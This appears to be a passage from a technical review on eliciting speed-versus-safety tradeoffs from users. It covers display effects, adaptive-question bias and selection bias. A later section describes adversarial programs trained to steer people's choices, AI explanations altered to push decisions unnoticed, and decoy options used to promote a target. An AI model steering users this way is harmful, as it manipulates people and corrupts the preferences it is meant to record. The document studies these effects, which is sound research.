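The meaning of a tradeoff weight depends on the scales of the attributes. When the weight on speed, w, is 0.5, one point of speed is worth one point of safety. If a designer multiplies all the safety scores by ten, the same user's weight on speed should rise to 10/11, or about 0.91. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people who state weights directly adjust them too little when the range of an attribute changes. A learner that infers w from choices makes this adjustment itself and avoids that mistake.

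Choices can still depend on the unit. In 2009 Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and John Lynch reported that people gave an attribute more weight when the same difference appeared as a larger number, for example when a phone plan listed dropped calls per 1,000 calls instead of per 100. On this evidence, showing safety scores from 0 to 100 beside speeds from 0 to 10 would move answers toward Careful.

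The range of an axis could have a similar effect. The difference in safety between Careful and Fast takes up two fifths of an axis that runs from 0 to 10, but the whole length of one that runs from 4 to 8. A user who judges by length would lean further toward Careful on the chart with the shorter range. Castillo's mixed results on ranges are a reason for caution, although he varied the range of the options and not the axis of a chart.

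Splitting an objective into parts also tends to raise its total weight. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed this in 1988 by asking people to weight either a broad objective or its components. A likely reason is that people start by giving every item they see equal weight and then adjust too little.

In the car example, a designer might replace the single safety score with separate scores for collisions, hard braking and near misses. If speed and the three safety scores were weighted equally, speed would get a weight of 0.25. Suppose a user whose own speed weight is w = 0.5 moves 30% of the way toward 0.25. She will answer as if w were 0.425 and choose Careful over Fast, just as she would if Careful had a bonus of 0.6.

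In experiments with incomplete product descriptions, buyers gave more weight to attributes for which every option had a value. If the learner has a speed for every policy but incident data for only some of them, the user may likewise rely more on speed.

### What recordings and averages leave out

Learners that train agents from human choices often show people short clips instead of scores. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds. The viewer sees how the agent moves, but not how the episode ends or how often moments like the one shown occur.

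Rare events are the main difficulty. Suppose Careful has 2 incidents per 1,000 trips and Fast has 6. If the user watches 20 randomly chosen trips from each, she has an 85% chance of seeing no incidents. She can still notice that Fast follows other cars closely, but the recordings give her almost no evidence about the incident rates. Since she can see the difference in speed on every trip, her answers are likely to favour Fast.

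In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by drawing samples. Both groups chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who drew samples. The sampling group gave too little weight to the less common outcome, a payoff of zero, partly because small samples often contained too few zeros.

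Average scores have the opposite weakness, since they include every rare event but hide how much outcomes vary. In the airport example from Shao and colleagues, the road takes 54 minutes on average and the subway always takes 60. Averages alone make the road look better, but the road occasionally takes three hours, so a traveller with a flight to catch may well prefer the subway.

A policy summary shows a few moments, selected by a program, that illustrate how an agent behaves. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects states where the best available action is worth much more than the worst. In their study, people who watched such summaries of agents playing Pac-Man were better at judging which agent was more capable. That judgment has a correct answer, so the study does not show how a summary affects a preference, such as one between speed and safety. A summary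 of a car's most critical moments would contain a much higher share of near misses than an ordinary week of driving. Unless the screen also shows how often near misses occur, the summary could push the user toward Careful.

A Pareto plot shows the whole front, which helps a user see how much safety they would give up for each gain in speed. But it shows each policy only as a point, and policies with similar scores can behave quite differently. In 2024, Zuzanna Osika and colleagues proposed grouping the policies by behaviour as well as scores, so that a user can examine a few groups instead of every point. They tested how well the grouping worked in four simulated environments, but these tests don't show how it would change people's choices. If the screen shows one representative per group, the choice of representatives also determines which policy appears in the middle.

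### Displaying what the learner assumes people judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's choices between its behaviours. Learning from these choices requires an assumption about what people judge when they compare two clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the display to try to make people fit this assumption without changing what they wanted.

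One common assumption is that people add up the rewards within the clip, a total known as the partial return. Another is that they judge regret, the value lost by choosing worse actions than the best available:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here V\*(s) is the total future reward from state s if the agent acts perfectly from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if it takes action a and then acts perfectly.

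Partial return and regret can rank the same two clips differently. In the experiments, a vehicle on a grid lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal. In one clip, it moves three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. In the other, it moves three steps toward the goal and collects no coins, for a partial return of −3. The coin clip leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal instead of two, so its regret is 4 and the other clip's is 0. With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the coin clip, and the regret model predicts 2%.

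In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rewards, then asked each to compare 35 to 50 pairs of paths. 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw only the paths. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their answers fitted the displayed quantity significantly better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). For most training set sizes, their answers also led more often than the control group's to a reward estimate that produced near-optimal behaviour.

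A real learner cannot display these numbers, because calculating them requires the user's rewards, which it does not have. So in a second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to calculate either regret or partial return, with ten people per group. Each group's answers again moved toward the model it had been taught (p < 0.01). Training in regret also improved the learned behaviour, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor results, so a better fit between answers and model does not guarantee a better policy.

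Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to a new game with different rewards. Training in partial return still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. They suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble focusing. In another experiment, they changed only the question, which had been "Which path do you prefer?" New wording brought answers closer to each model, but the change was significant only for some models in some settings.

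These results show that people with the same goal can give different answers because of a number on the screen. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the results do not show that a display can change a user's own balance of speed and safety. The method could also bias answers toward the learner's own estimate of w if the displayed scores were based on that estimate. For example, if a user's weight is 0.45 and the learner's estimate is 0.6, a user who moves halfway toward the displayed scores answers as if her weight were 0.525 and chooses Fast. A learner that updates the scores and relies on new answers will gradually correct this error, but the error will remain if the learner stops early or the user fully trusts the scores.

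### Safety as incidents per 1,000 trips

Suppose a designer replaces the 0–10 safety score with incidents per 1,000 trips, where each safety point lost adds one incident. Careful then has 2 incidents, Fast has 6 and Extreme has 8. The conversion is exact, so a user who understood both scales and applied the same tradeoff would give the same answers. The experiments suggest several ways real users' answers could change.

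| Finding | What changes on the screen | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| Larger numbers have more influence | The gap between Careful and Fast is still 4 | None |
| People weigh losses more than gains | A score to gain becomes a harm to avoid | Toward safety |
| People judge differences relative to the range | The 0–10 limits disappear, and the policies shown run from 2 to 8 | Toward safety |
| People neglect what they cannot judge alone | The user does not know whether 6 incidents is a lot | Toward speed, if she sees one policy at a time |

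The predicted shift in the first row depends on the denominator. The gap would be 40 per 10,000 trips, which predicts a shift toward safety, but only 0.4 per 100 trips, which predicts a shift toward speed. So a designer could move answers in either direction with three accurate displays.

To estimate the size of a shift, let k be the factor by which the new display enlarges differences in safety in the user's mind. A learner that ignores the display will record

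w′ = w / (w + k(1 − w))

If the user judges purely by range, the gap of 4 grows from two fifths of the scale to two thirds, so k is 1.67. The learner would then record a weight of 0.375 for a user at w = 0.5. This shift is probably an upper limit for the range effect, because the evidence for it is mixed. The table points toward safety overall for a side-by-side query, but the predictions conflict for policies shown one at a time.

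### Distortion or better understanding

A shift toward safety could also mean that the new display is better. Users can learn little from a safety score of 4 about what will happen in the car. With the incident rates, a user who makes 500 trips a year can work out that Fast means about three incidents a year and Careful about one. If she then chooses Careful, she may have understood the tradeoff for the first time.

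Asking users which display they like is not enough to tell the difference, since they may like one because it makes a hard tradeoff easy to ignore. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected the desirability of outcomes. Pommeranz and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people disliked having to make explicit tradeoffs, and note that this does not make the resulting decisions worse.

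A study can separate the two if it gives participants a goal, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. Half the participants might earn money according to w = 0.6, which makes Fast the correct choice, and the other half according to w = 0.4, which makes Careful correct. With β = 1, both groups choose correctly 69% of the time. A display that helps people understand the options raises accuracy in both groups, to 83% if it doubles β. A display that gives Careful a bonus of 0.4 raises accuracy to 77% in the group that should choose Careful and lowers it to 60% in the other.

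People's own preferences have no right answer to check against, but a study could vary what people know. Researchers would randomly assign participants to see either scores or incident rates, and explain to half of each group how to convert one into the other. If the explanation moves the score group's choices toward those of the incident group, the incident rates had given people information that they had not got from the scores. If it moves the incident group's choices toward those of the score group, the incident rates had probably misled people. If the choices still differ between the two groups that received the explanation, the display affects choices even when people have the same information. The study would need about 390 people in each of the four groups to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

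## Surveys and simulations with adaptive questions

Market researchers have decades of experience with questions that depend on earlier answers. In conjoint analysis, they use people's judgements of whole products to estimate how much those people value each feature. One of the best-known versions is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), which Sawtooth Software first released in the 1980s. According to Sawtooth Software's *Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA)*, the method was the most popular form of conjoint analysis in the 1990s, though fewer researchers use it today.

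In ACA, a respondent first rates how important each feature is to her. The program then shows her pairs of products and asks for a number showing which she prefers and how strongly. According to Sawtooth Software's *Choosing the Next Paired-Comparison Question*, the program selects features that have seldom appeared together, works out every way of combining them into two products, and shows the two that are "as nearly equal as possible in estimated utility". Market researchers call this rule utility balance.

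### How an error in one answer shapes the next question

*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) showed that utility balance can skew the estimates even if the respondent's preferences never change. In the simplest case, which has two features, suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth *a* points to the respondent and a logo is worth *b* points, with *a* larger than *b*. The program first asks her to compare a bag that has only the handle with one that has only the logo. Her answer is *a* − *b* + *e*, where *e* is a random error that averages zero.

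The second question is about one feature alone. The program picks whichever feature now seems to be worth less, because a bag with that feature looks closer to a tie with a plain bag. There are two possibilities:

- If the first answer was positive, the program asks about the logo. It then estimates the handle's value by adding the first answer to the logo's value, so the estimate for the handle contains e.
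- If the first answer was negative, the program asks about the handle. It estimates the logo's value by subtracting the first answer from the handle's value, so the estimate for the logo contains −e.

A large negative error e would have made the first answer negative, so when the program asks about the logo, e is positive on average. When it asks about the handle, e must be negative, and subtracting it raises the estimate for the logo. In both cases, the error tends to inflate the estimate for the feature the program didn't ask about.

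Over many sessions, the two features come out too high by the same number of points. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this number is

bias = σφ((a − b)/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With a = 30, b = 20 and σ = 20, the bias is 7 points, so the average estimates are 37 for the handle and 27 for the logo. The logo's share of the total rises from 0.40 to 0.42, because the same 7 points are a larger proportion of a smaller value. (The proof in the *Technical Appendix* ends with a sentence that has the larger value proportionally more inflated, but the algebra above it shows the opposite.)

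Hauser and Toubia compare the general problem to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders compete for something worth the same to all of them, the winner is often the one who overestimated its value most. Similarly, two products can look tied because the respondent likes them equally or because errors in her earlier answers have hidden a difference. A program that picks the pair that looks most evenly matched from many, such as the 1,470 possible pairs in one of their simulations, will often pick one with a hidden difference. The respondent's answer then shows a larger gap than the program predicted.

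### A thousand identical respondents

To see how large the bias could be, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents with identical preferences. Each answered 20 questions about a laptop bag, with errors that averaged zero. The bag had nine features and a price of either $100 or $70. The table shows some of the results. The dollar values come from comparing each feature with the $30 price difference.

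| Feature | True value | Average estimate | True value in dollars | Estimate in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 15 | 15 |
| Lower price | 20 | 23.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 75 | 70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 150 | 142 |

Every estimated value was too high, the smaller ones by about 18% and the larger ones by about 11%. Since the value of the lower price was among the smaller ones, the estimates understated how much money the most important features were worth. A manufacturer who could add the boot for $145 should have done so, but it would not have seemed worthwhile based on the estimates.

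Most of the inflation cancels out in a tradeoff weight, which depends on the ratio of two values. If the lower price and the boot were the only objectives, the weight on price would be 0.167, but the learner would record 0.175. That error is less than 0.01, whereas a display bonus of 0.4 would cause an error of 0.05 when the user compares Fast with Careful.

Hauser and Toubia then tested whether the bias came from the near ties themselves or from the way earlier errors had influenced the choice of questions. They kept the questions the program had chosen but gave every answer a new random error. The average overestimate fell from about 6.5 points to −0.5, which was not significantly different from zero, so the near ties alone did not cause the bias.

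In another simulation, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that this could give the false impression that people's preferences were changing during the survey. Likewise, if an adaptive learner's estimate of w moves steadily in one direction during a session, the user's preferences may not have changed.

### A survey with fixed and adaptive questions

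The Hauser and Toubia paper also includes survey data from real people, collected for a 2003 study by Toubia and others. The researchers randomly assigned 88 people to answer fixed questions about the laptop bag and 80 to answer questions chosen by ACA. The estimates, based on 16 questions per person, were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. The handle's estimated value was $15.54 in the fixed group and $27.91 in the adaptive group, so a manufacturer charging $20 for it would have expected the average customer to buy it based on the adaptive questions but not the fixed ones.

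If the handle and the $30 discount were the only two objectives, the recorded weight on the handle would be 0.34 with fixed questions and 0.48 with adaptive ones. In the simulation, the weight on the handle didn't change, because both values rose by the same percentage. The simulation also inflated every value, whereas the survey estimates for three of the ten features were lower in the adaptive group. So the winner's curse is unlikely to be the main reason for the survey results.

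Hauser and Toubia call the comparison only suggestive because the two groups were different people, whose preferences may have differed by chance, and because even the estimates from fixed questions contain response errors. They put the bias from adaptive selection at about 12% to 18% and the response error at about 21% of total utility. They conclude that the bias should matter only for decisions that are highly sensitive to the estimates.

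The questions may also have changed how people answered. Paul Green, Abba Krieger and Manoj Agarwal suggested in 1991 that respondents try to use the whole rating scale. If so, a person who sees only evenly matched products might report a strong preference where she would otherwise have reported a weak one. Hauser and Toubia did not include this effect in their simulation, but they note that it would add to the inflation. Because each group's values were estimated from a different set of questions, comparing the survey estimates can't separate the effect of people's answers from the effect of the calculation.

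In this survey, the estimated response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions than for the fixed ones, so the adaptive questions did not make people more careful. Some researchers had argued the opposite, that hard comparisons hold people's attention and lead to better answers.

### Choices and ratings

The case against utility balance is weaker for questions that ask only for a choice, as most policy queries do. A choice reveals more when the options are close to a tie, as the selection formulas showed, so some utility balance makes choice questions more efficient. A near tie has no such advantage for ratings, and looking for one restricts which products the program can compare. In simulations by Hauser and Toubia, this restriction made ACA's questions 26.5% less efficient than fixed ones.

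They also tested adaptive choice questions, using a polyhedral method on 200 simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions. The errors in the estimated values did not differ significantly from those with fixed questions. This suggests that adaptive choice questions may avoid the bias they found with ratings, although they tested only one selection rule.

Adaptive questions can also bias a learner that combines answers from many people, even if nobody makes errors. In the two-feature case, suppose people value the features differently. The program asks a person about the handle alone only if she values it less than the logo, so the average of these answers understates the handle's value to the whole population. When Hauser and Toubia simulated people with different preferences and fitted one set of values to everyone's answers, the estimates were 41% too low. A company that fits one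 set of weights to all its users could make the same mistake, even if its estimate for each user is reasonable.

### When the selection rule can be ignored

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that an analyst who uses the full likelihood can ignore how the program chose its questions. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown preference. For two questions, q₁ and q₂, with responses r₁ and r₂, it is

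P(r₁, q₂, r₂ | q₁, w) = P(r₁ | q₁, w) × Q(q₂ | q₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | q₂, w)

The middle factor, Q, is the probability that the program picks the second question given the first response. The program has no access to w, so its choice can depend only on the first question and response. Q is therefore the same for every possible w, and it drops out when the learner compares one weight with another. Bayes' rule gives the same updated probabilities whether the program chose the question with a formula or by tossing a coin.

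This is consistent with the bias in the two-feature case, because the two results concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia hold the true values fixed and average over many sessions with different errors. A Bayesian learner averages over all the preferences a user might have. If it starts with the right probabilities for those preferences, its estimates already account for the chance that an apparent tie isn't real, but they can still be too high on average for a particular kind of user.

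Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to choices and found that it holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question. They simulated 10,000 people who each saw 16 menus of monthly transport plans. The first two menus were random, and each later menu showed the three plans that the system expected the person to like best. On average, the simulated people valued access to public transport at $100 a month, and an analysis of all 16 menus estimated $98.50.

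When Danaf and colleagues left out the two random menus and used only the third, the estimate was $191. With 14 adaptive menus, the estimate returned to $100, but the estimated average appeal of buying any plan was still too high. Survey researchers who discard a practice question can therefore create a bias if the answer influenced what they asked next. Danaf and colleagues also point out that Hauser and Toubia had left ACA's initial importance ratings out of their estimates. That omission can't fully explain the bias, because nothing is left out in the two-feature case.

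Even with all the data, Danaf and colleagues claim only that the estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the sample grows. A short session with one user can still give a biased estimate.

### When the question alters the answer

The likelihood argument depends on the response model P(r | q, w). Suppose a decoy gives Fast a bonus that the model leaves out. The factor Q still drops out, because the learner chose its question based on recorded answers. But the model assigns the wrong probability to the response, and keeping every answer does not correct that.

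A lasting change in the preference also invalidates the argument. Suppose a user compares Fast with Careful twenty times, with w = 0.4 for the first ten answers and w = 0.6 for the last ten. With β = 1, she picks Fast 31% of the time at first and 69% later. Her answers split evenly overall, so a learner that assumes a fixed weight records w = 0.5, which was never her weight. It then predicts that she will choose Fast half the time, when she would choose it 69% of the time.

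An analyst could add terms to the response model for decoys, earlier questions or a changing weight. If those terms were correct, the selection rule would again drop out, but the analyst would first need to know how questions affect people. Danaf and colleagues explicitly leave such effects aside. They note that the harder questions adaptive surveys can produce may lead to cognitive biases, and that fatigue and learning during a survey may also bias the results.

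### Simulated users who change their moral preferences

Changing preferences are a practical concern when people make moral judgements. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of ten daily sessions, and the weights many of them placed on patients' features varied considerably from one session to the next. On some repeated questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Answers seemed to vary more when people found the question difficult.

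Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations to test how well adaptive questions cope with such changes. In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions. One of their two active learners fits a boundary between the comparisons it expects the user to answer one way and those it expects her to answer the other way, then asks about a comparison near that boundary. The other is Bayesian and picks the question with the highest information gain. They compared both with a learner that asks random questions.

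Each simulated user judged cases by a weighted sum of their features and changed her weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 of up to 50 comparisons. In the main tests, Keswani and colleagues programmed four kinds of change:

- The user simplifies her judgement by keeping only the feature that mattered most to her.
- The user simplifies it by keeping one feature at random.
- The user starts with a single feature and then takes all of them into account.
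- The user replaces all her weights with new random ones.

They measured how often the learned weights predicted the user's new choices in 1,000 other comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated users. Before the change, both active learners did better than random questions. Afterwards, the result depended on the number of features and the timing of the change.

With five features, the Bayesian learner usually recovered well after users' preferences changed. When users kept only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, the learner overtook random questioning within another 10. Even when users replaced all their weights, it overtook random questioning within 20 on average. The other active learner took longer, and both recovered more slowly and less completely when the change came later.

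With ten features, active learning often lost its advantage. When users dropped all but their most important feature after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The same was true when users replaced all their weights. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the active learners' dependence on earlier answers, which no longer describe the user.

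The car example suggests why the number of features matters. Suppose the learner has narrowed w to about 0.3 and is asking about policies that tie at that weight. If the user's weight then changes to 0.7, she will pick the faster policy nearly every time, which shows that her weight is above 0.3 but gives little information about how far above. With two objectives, the learner has only one number to correct, and her answers show which direction to move it. With ten objectives, it has nine tradeoffs to correct, and questions designed to refine the old estimate may be poorly suited to most of them. Random questions are spread more widely, so some will happen to compare policies that nearly tie under the user's new weights.

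Keswani and colleagues suggest that a learner could ignore a certain number of early answers, or give older answers less weight, if the user's preferences are known to be unstable at first. Danaf and colleagues instead advise keeping every answer. Dropping the early answers is safe if they contain no information about the later preference. But if a user simplifies her judgement by keeping only her most important feature, her old answers still show which feature that was. A learner would do better to model the change than to discard the answers.

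### Noisy preferences and the wrong kind of model

Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of noise. When the user had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes, most often when the options were close, the Bayesian learner kept its advantage over random questions, even with a lot of noise. When the user drew slightly different weights for every question, both active learners did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level.

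A user who works out her preference afresh each time may be more like the second case. Adaptive questions would then offer little benefit to offset the risk of influencing her answers. But the simulated weights vary at random around a fixed average, so this test leaves out the lasting influence that an early question had in the noise experiments.

Some of the simulated users did not follow a weighted sum. When they used if-then rules, such as favouring any patient above a certain age, and there were few features, the active learners did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, the Bayesian learner did slightly better. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when users relied on many features that were not available to the learner. The user who multiplies speed by safety is a similar case.

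### Selection bias in recommender systems

Recommender systems often begin by asking new users which kinds of films or music they like. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, studied what happens when such a system learns from an unrepresentative set of answers. People mostly rate popular items or items they expect to like, so a company's recorded ratings are not a random sample of people's opinions.

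Gupta and colleagues found no public dataset of preference questions and answers, so they built a substitute from 15,400 users' ratings of 1,000 songs on a music service. They grouped the songs into artificial topics and treated each user's ratings of the songs in a topic as that user's opinion of the topic. The data also included ratings of randomly selected songs, which they used to check the predictions.

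A standard model trained on the songs that users had chosen to rate was wrong by about 1.3 rating points on average. Gupta and colleagues cut this error to about 0.83 by weighting each rating by the inverse of its probability of appearing in the data, so that a rating with a 10% chance of appearing counted ten times as much as one that was certain to appear. The model's ranking of the topics improved much less, from a score of about 0.746 to 0.751, where 1 is perfect.

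The likelihood argument doesn't remove this kind of bias because the user decides which ratings the system gets. That decision can depend on opinions the system never observes, so the probability that a rating appears doesn't cancel out of the comparison. An adaptive learner is in a better position if it chooses every question itself and keeps every answer, but it loses this advantage if users can skip questions, for example because they dislike both policies.

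Gupta and colleagues show that a system can misjudge people by learning from the wrong selection of answers. Their simulation doesn't show whether asking about a topic changes what a person thinks of it, because it used only ratings collected beforehand.

### What simulated users cannot show

Simulations are useful because the researcher knows the true preference. Hauser and Toubia could replace the errors in every answer while keeping the questions the same, which no one can do with real people. But a simulated user changes only as her programmer decides. In the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, the user changed her weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, regardless of what the learner had asked. The results show how well a learner adapts to a change, but they can't show whether its questions would cause one.

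A programmer could simulate a user whose preferences shift toward speed every time she sees a fast policy. The simulation would show what happens to the recorded weight if people behave that way, but the programmer would have to assume the size of the effect. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which real people answer both adaptive and random questions.

Even then, comparing the recorded weights would not separate the questions' effect on people from their effect on the estimates. In data from ordinary adaptive sessions, the direction of causation is also unclear. If a user sees many fast policies and ends with a high weight on speed, the questions may have changed her mind, or the learner may have shown her those policies because she already preferred speed.

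An experiment could separate these explanations by reusing question lists. Researchers would save the lists that the learner produced for users who leaned toward speed and for users who leaned toward safety. They would give each new participant one of these lists at random, and her answers would not change the questions. Everyone would then answer the same few questions about policies that appeared on neither list. A reliable difference between the two groups' final answers would show that the earlier questions had influenced them.

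## Whether the choice of questions can steer a user

An experiment with reused question lists could show that some questions change people's answers, but not how a learner came to ask them. Steering is deliberate when someone builds or trains the selector to obtain particular answers. In **drift**, the selection rule is meant only to measure the preference, but its questions accidentally push the answers in one direction, and the user may see the same screen as in deliberate steering.

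According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents*, companies design many online shopping aids, such as General Motors' Auto Choice Advisor, to influence buyers as well as help them. Some of these aids work much like a query loop, asking about the buyer's preferences and then producing a sorted list of products.

### Programs trained to move people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far a program can steer people when that is its only purpose. They first fitted a neural network to the choices people made in an ordinary version of a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this model, because training it on people would have taken far too long. They rewarded the adversary whenever the model behaved as they had specified. Finally, new participants did the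 task with the adversary controlling part of it.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | People modelled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which square would pay on each trial | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Press a key for one symbol, hold back for another | The order of the symbols | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random order |
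| Invest money with a partner | The share the partner repaid | 232 | 209 and 155 | The partner earned more, or the two earnings came closer |

In the first task, each payment was one cent, and the adversary had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square over the session. The squares were equally good overall, so an even split of choices would have been the natural result. But the adversary could choose when to assign the payments. In simulations, it first assigned them steadily to the target square. Once the model predicted that the player would keep choosing the target, the adversary assigned payments to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. When a player tended to return to the target straight after trying the other square, the adversary put the other square's payments on those return trials.

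Steering people's choices depended on having a good model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. Against the model of human players, the same adversary succeeded only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded 76% of the time against the model and 70% against real people, so it was less effective on people even when the model was roughly right.

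In the second task, the rare symbol appeared on 10% of 350 trials, and people had to avoid pressing the key when it did. The adversary could not see anyone's responses. It moved more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to slip, without bunching them so closely that people became alert. This added about two errors per person. (Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.)

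The third task had ten rounds. In each, the participant received 20 units of money and could pass some of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' total earnings, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can serve a purpose many participants might approve of.

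For the second and third tasks, the comparison data came from the people whose choices had trained the model. The experimenters collected those data first, so they did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. A difference between the groups could explain part of the results.

### How far these results apply to preferences

None of these experiments asked participants which of two things they valued more. In the first task, participants wanted payments, and the adversary influenced their beliefs about where to find them, so favouring the target was a sensible response to what they had seen. The second task measured lapses of attention, and the third measured how much participants would trust a partner.

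The adversary also had more power in the first and third tasks than a learner usually has. It decided how much money people received, whereas a learner that asks about driving policies pays the user nothing for choosing Fast. The adversary decided what people saw next, as a query selector does, only in the second task, and the effect there was modest.

The first task is most relevant to a learner that shows recordings instead of scores. Suppose it has recorded hundreds of trips with each policy. It could show the user trips on which Fast arrived early without incident and trips on which Careful sat behind a slow lorry. Every recording would be genuine, just as the adversary did assign 25 payments to each square. The user would probably lean toward Fast, even if the balance she wants between speed and safety had not changed.

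More recent experiments came closer to this situation. Researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people toward particular decisions. This worked in several tasks, and people often noticed nothing unusual about the explanations. However, they were using advice to make decisions, not reporting a tradeoff for the system to record.

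### Adding options to promote a target

A selector can also steer by adding options to a set. In *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) study a problem they call promotion. A group of people chooses from a basic set, and someone may add any number of options from a larger pool to make a target the favourite, among the basic options, of as many people as possible. Whether this can work depends on the response model.

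A decoy cannot work under the logistic model, because adding options never changes the order of the target and its rivals. A learner that relies on this model therefore cannot plan a decoy, but it could show one without detecting it.

The context-dependent model, one of three alternatives that Tomlinson and Benson analyse, lets every option in a set change the utility of the others:

u(A in the set) = u(A) + sum of the pulls on A from the other options

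A user at w = 0.4 prefers Careful by 0.8 points, so one decoy that raises Fast by 0.4 points would still leave Careful ahead. Three such decoys would raise Fast by 1.2 points and put it ahead, if their effects add up as the model assumes.

In the nested logit model, people choose a category first and then an option within it. An added option can never raise the target's share, but it can lower a rival's share by more than it lowers the target's. Suppose a user picks Careful 60% of the time and Fast 40%. If a near-copy of Careful takes half of Careful's choices, each gets 30%, and Fast becomes the most chosen policy with the same 40%. In the last model, elimination by aspects, people repeatedly pick a feature and discard every option that lacks it. An added option that shares features with the rival but not with the target takes choices only from the rival.

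Tomlinson and Benson prove that promotion is NP-hard in all three models, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof for the context-dependent model shows where the difficulty comes from. A target starts at a utility of 1, with one rival at t and another at −t. Each added option has a size z, and it raises the target by z and the second rival by 2z. If the sizes add up to s, the three utilities are

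target: 1 + s  first rival: t  second rival: 2s − t

When s and t are whole numbers, the target comes first only if s equals t. If s is smaller, the first rival beats or ties the target, and if s is larger, the second rival does. Finding options whose sizes add up to a given number is a well-known hard problem when the pool is large.

This difficulty does little to protect someone answering queries, because a screen has room for only a few policies. If a learner can add one or two from a pool of 50, there are 1,275 possibilities, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Promotion is also easy in some special cases. For example, if there are only two basic options and the added options change everyone's utilities in the same way, the best plan is to add every option that helps the target more than its rival.

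Tomlinson and Benson tested promotion on data from about 97,000 purchases of Allstate insurance. They fitted the context-dependent model separately to homeowners and other customers, then tried to promote the less popular policy in every pair drawn from 24 policies. Promotion was possible for 252 of the 276 pairs. A simple method that added the most helpful policy at each step failed for 37% of those 252 pairs. Their own algorithm found nearly all the solutions with far less computation than checking every set.

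These success rates describe the fitted model, since no customer saw the sets that the algorithm designed. Some of those sets may have been much larger than the sets people had viewed. The fitted pulls may also not all be causal. If customers who care about low prices tend to view cheap policies, the presence of a cheap policy partly reflects what the customer already wanted, and adding one could have no effect.

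### Asking about an attribute can make it matter more

In 2003, Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray ran a controlled shopping experiment to test whether people give more weight to an attribute when a shopping agent includes it. They found strong evidence that the included attributes became more prominent in people's purchases. The effect could also persist into later choices made without an agent, although the experiment does not show how long it would last in ordinary life.

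This experiment is the most relevant of the steering experiments to preference elicitation because it concerns how much attributes matter to people. It needed no adversary and no model of anyone's behaviour. A seller could use the effect deliberately by building an agent around the attributes on which its products do well. But an agent with a neutral purpose also has to leave some attributes out, and would presumably have the same effect.

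With only two objectives, the effect may not show up in the learner's record. Every question about Fast and Careful involves both speed and safety, so if both become more prominent to the same degree, w does not change. With a third objective, such as comfort, the effect could change the record. Suppose a user cares equally about all three, and the learner asks only about speed and safety because it is least certain about those weights. If those questions raised each of the two weights by half, comfort would fall from a third of the total to a quarter. The size of this shift is invented. Häubl and Murray offer three possible explanations for their result, so it is hard to say whether it would carry over to questions about policies.

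### An illustration of drift

The example below uses assumed numbers, not experimental results, to show how a neutral selection rule could change the recorded weight.

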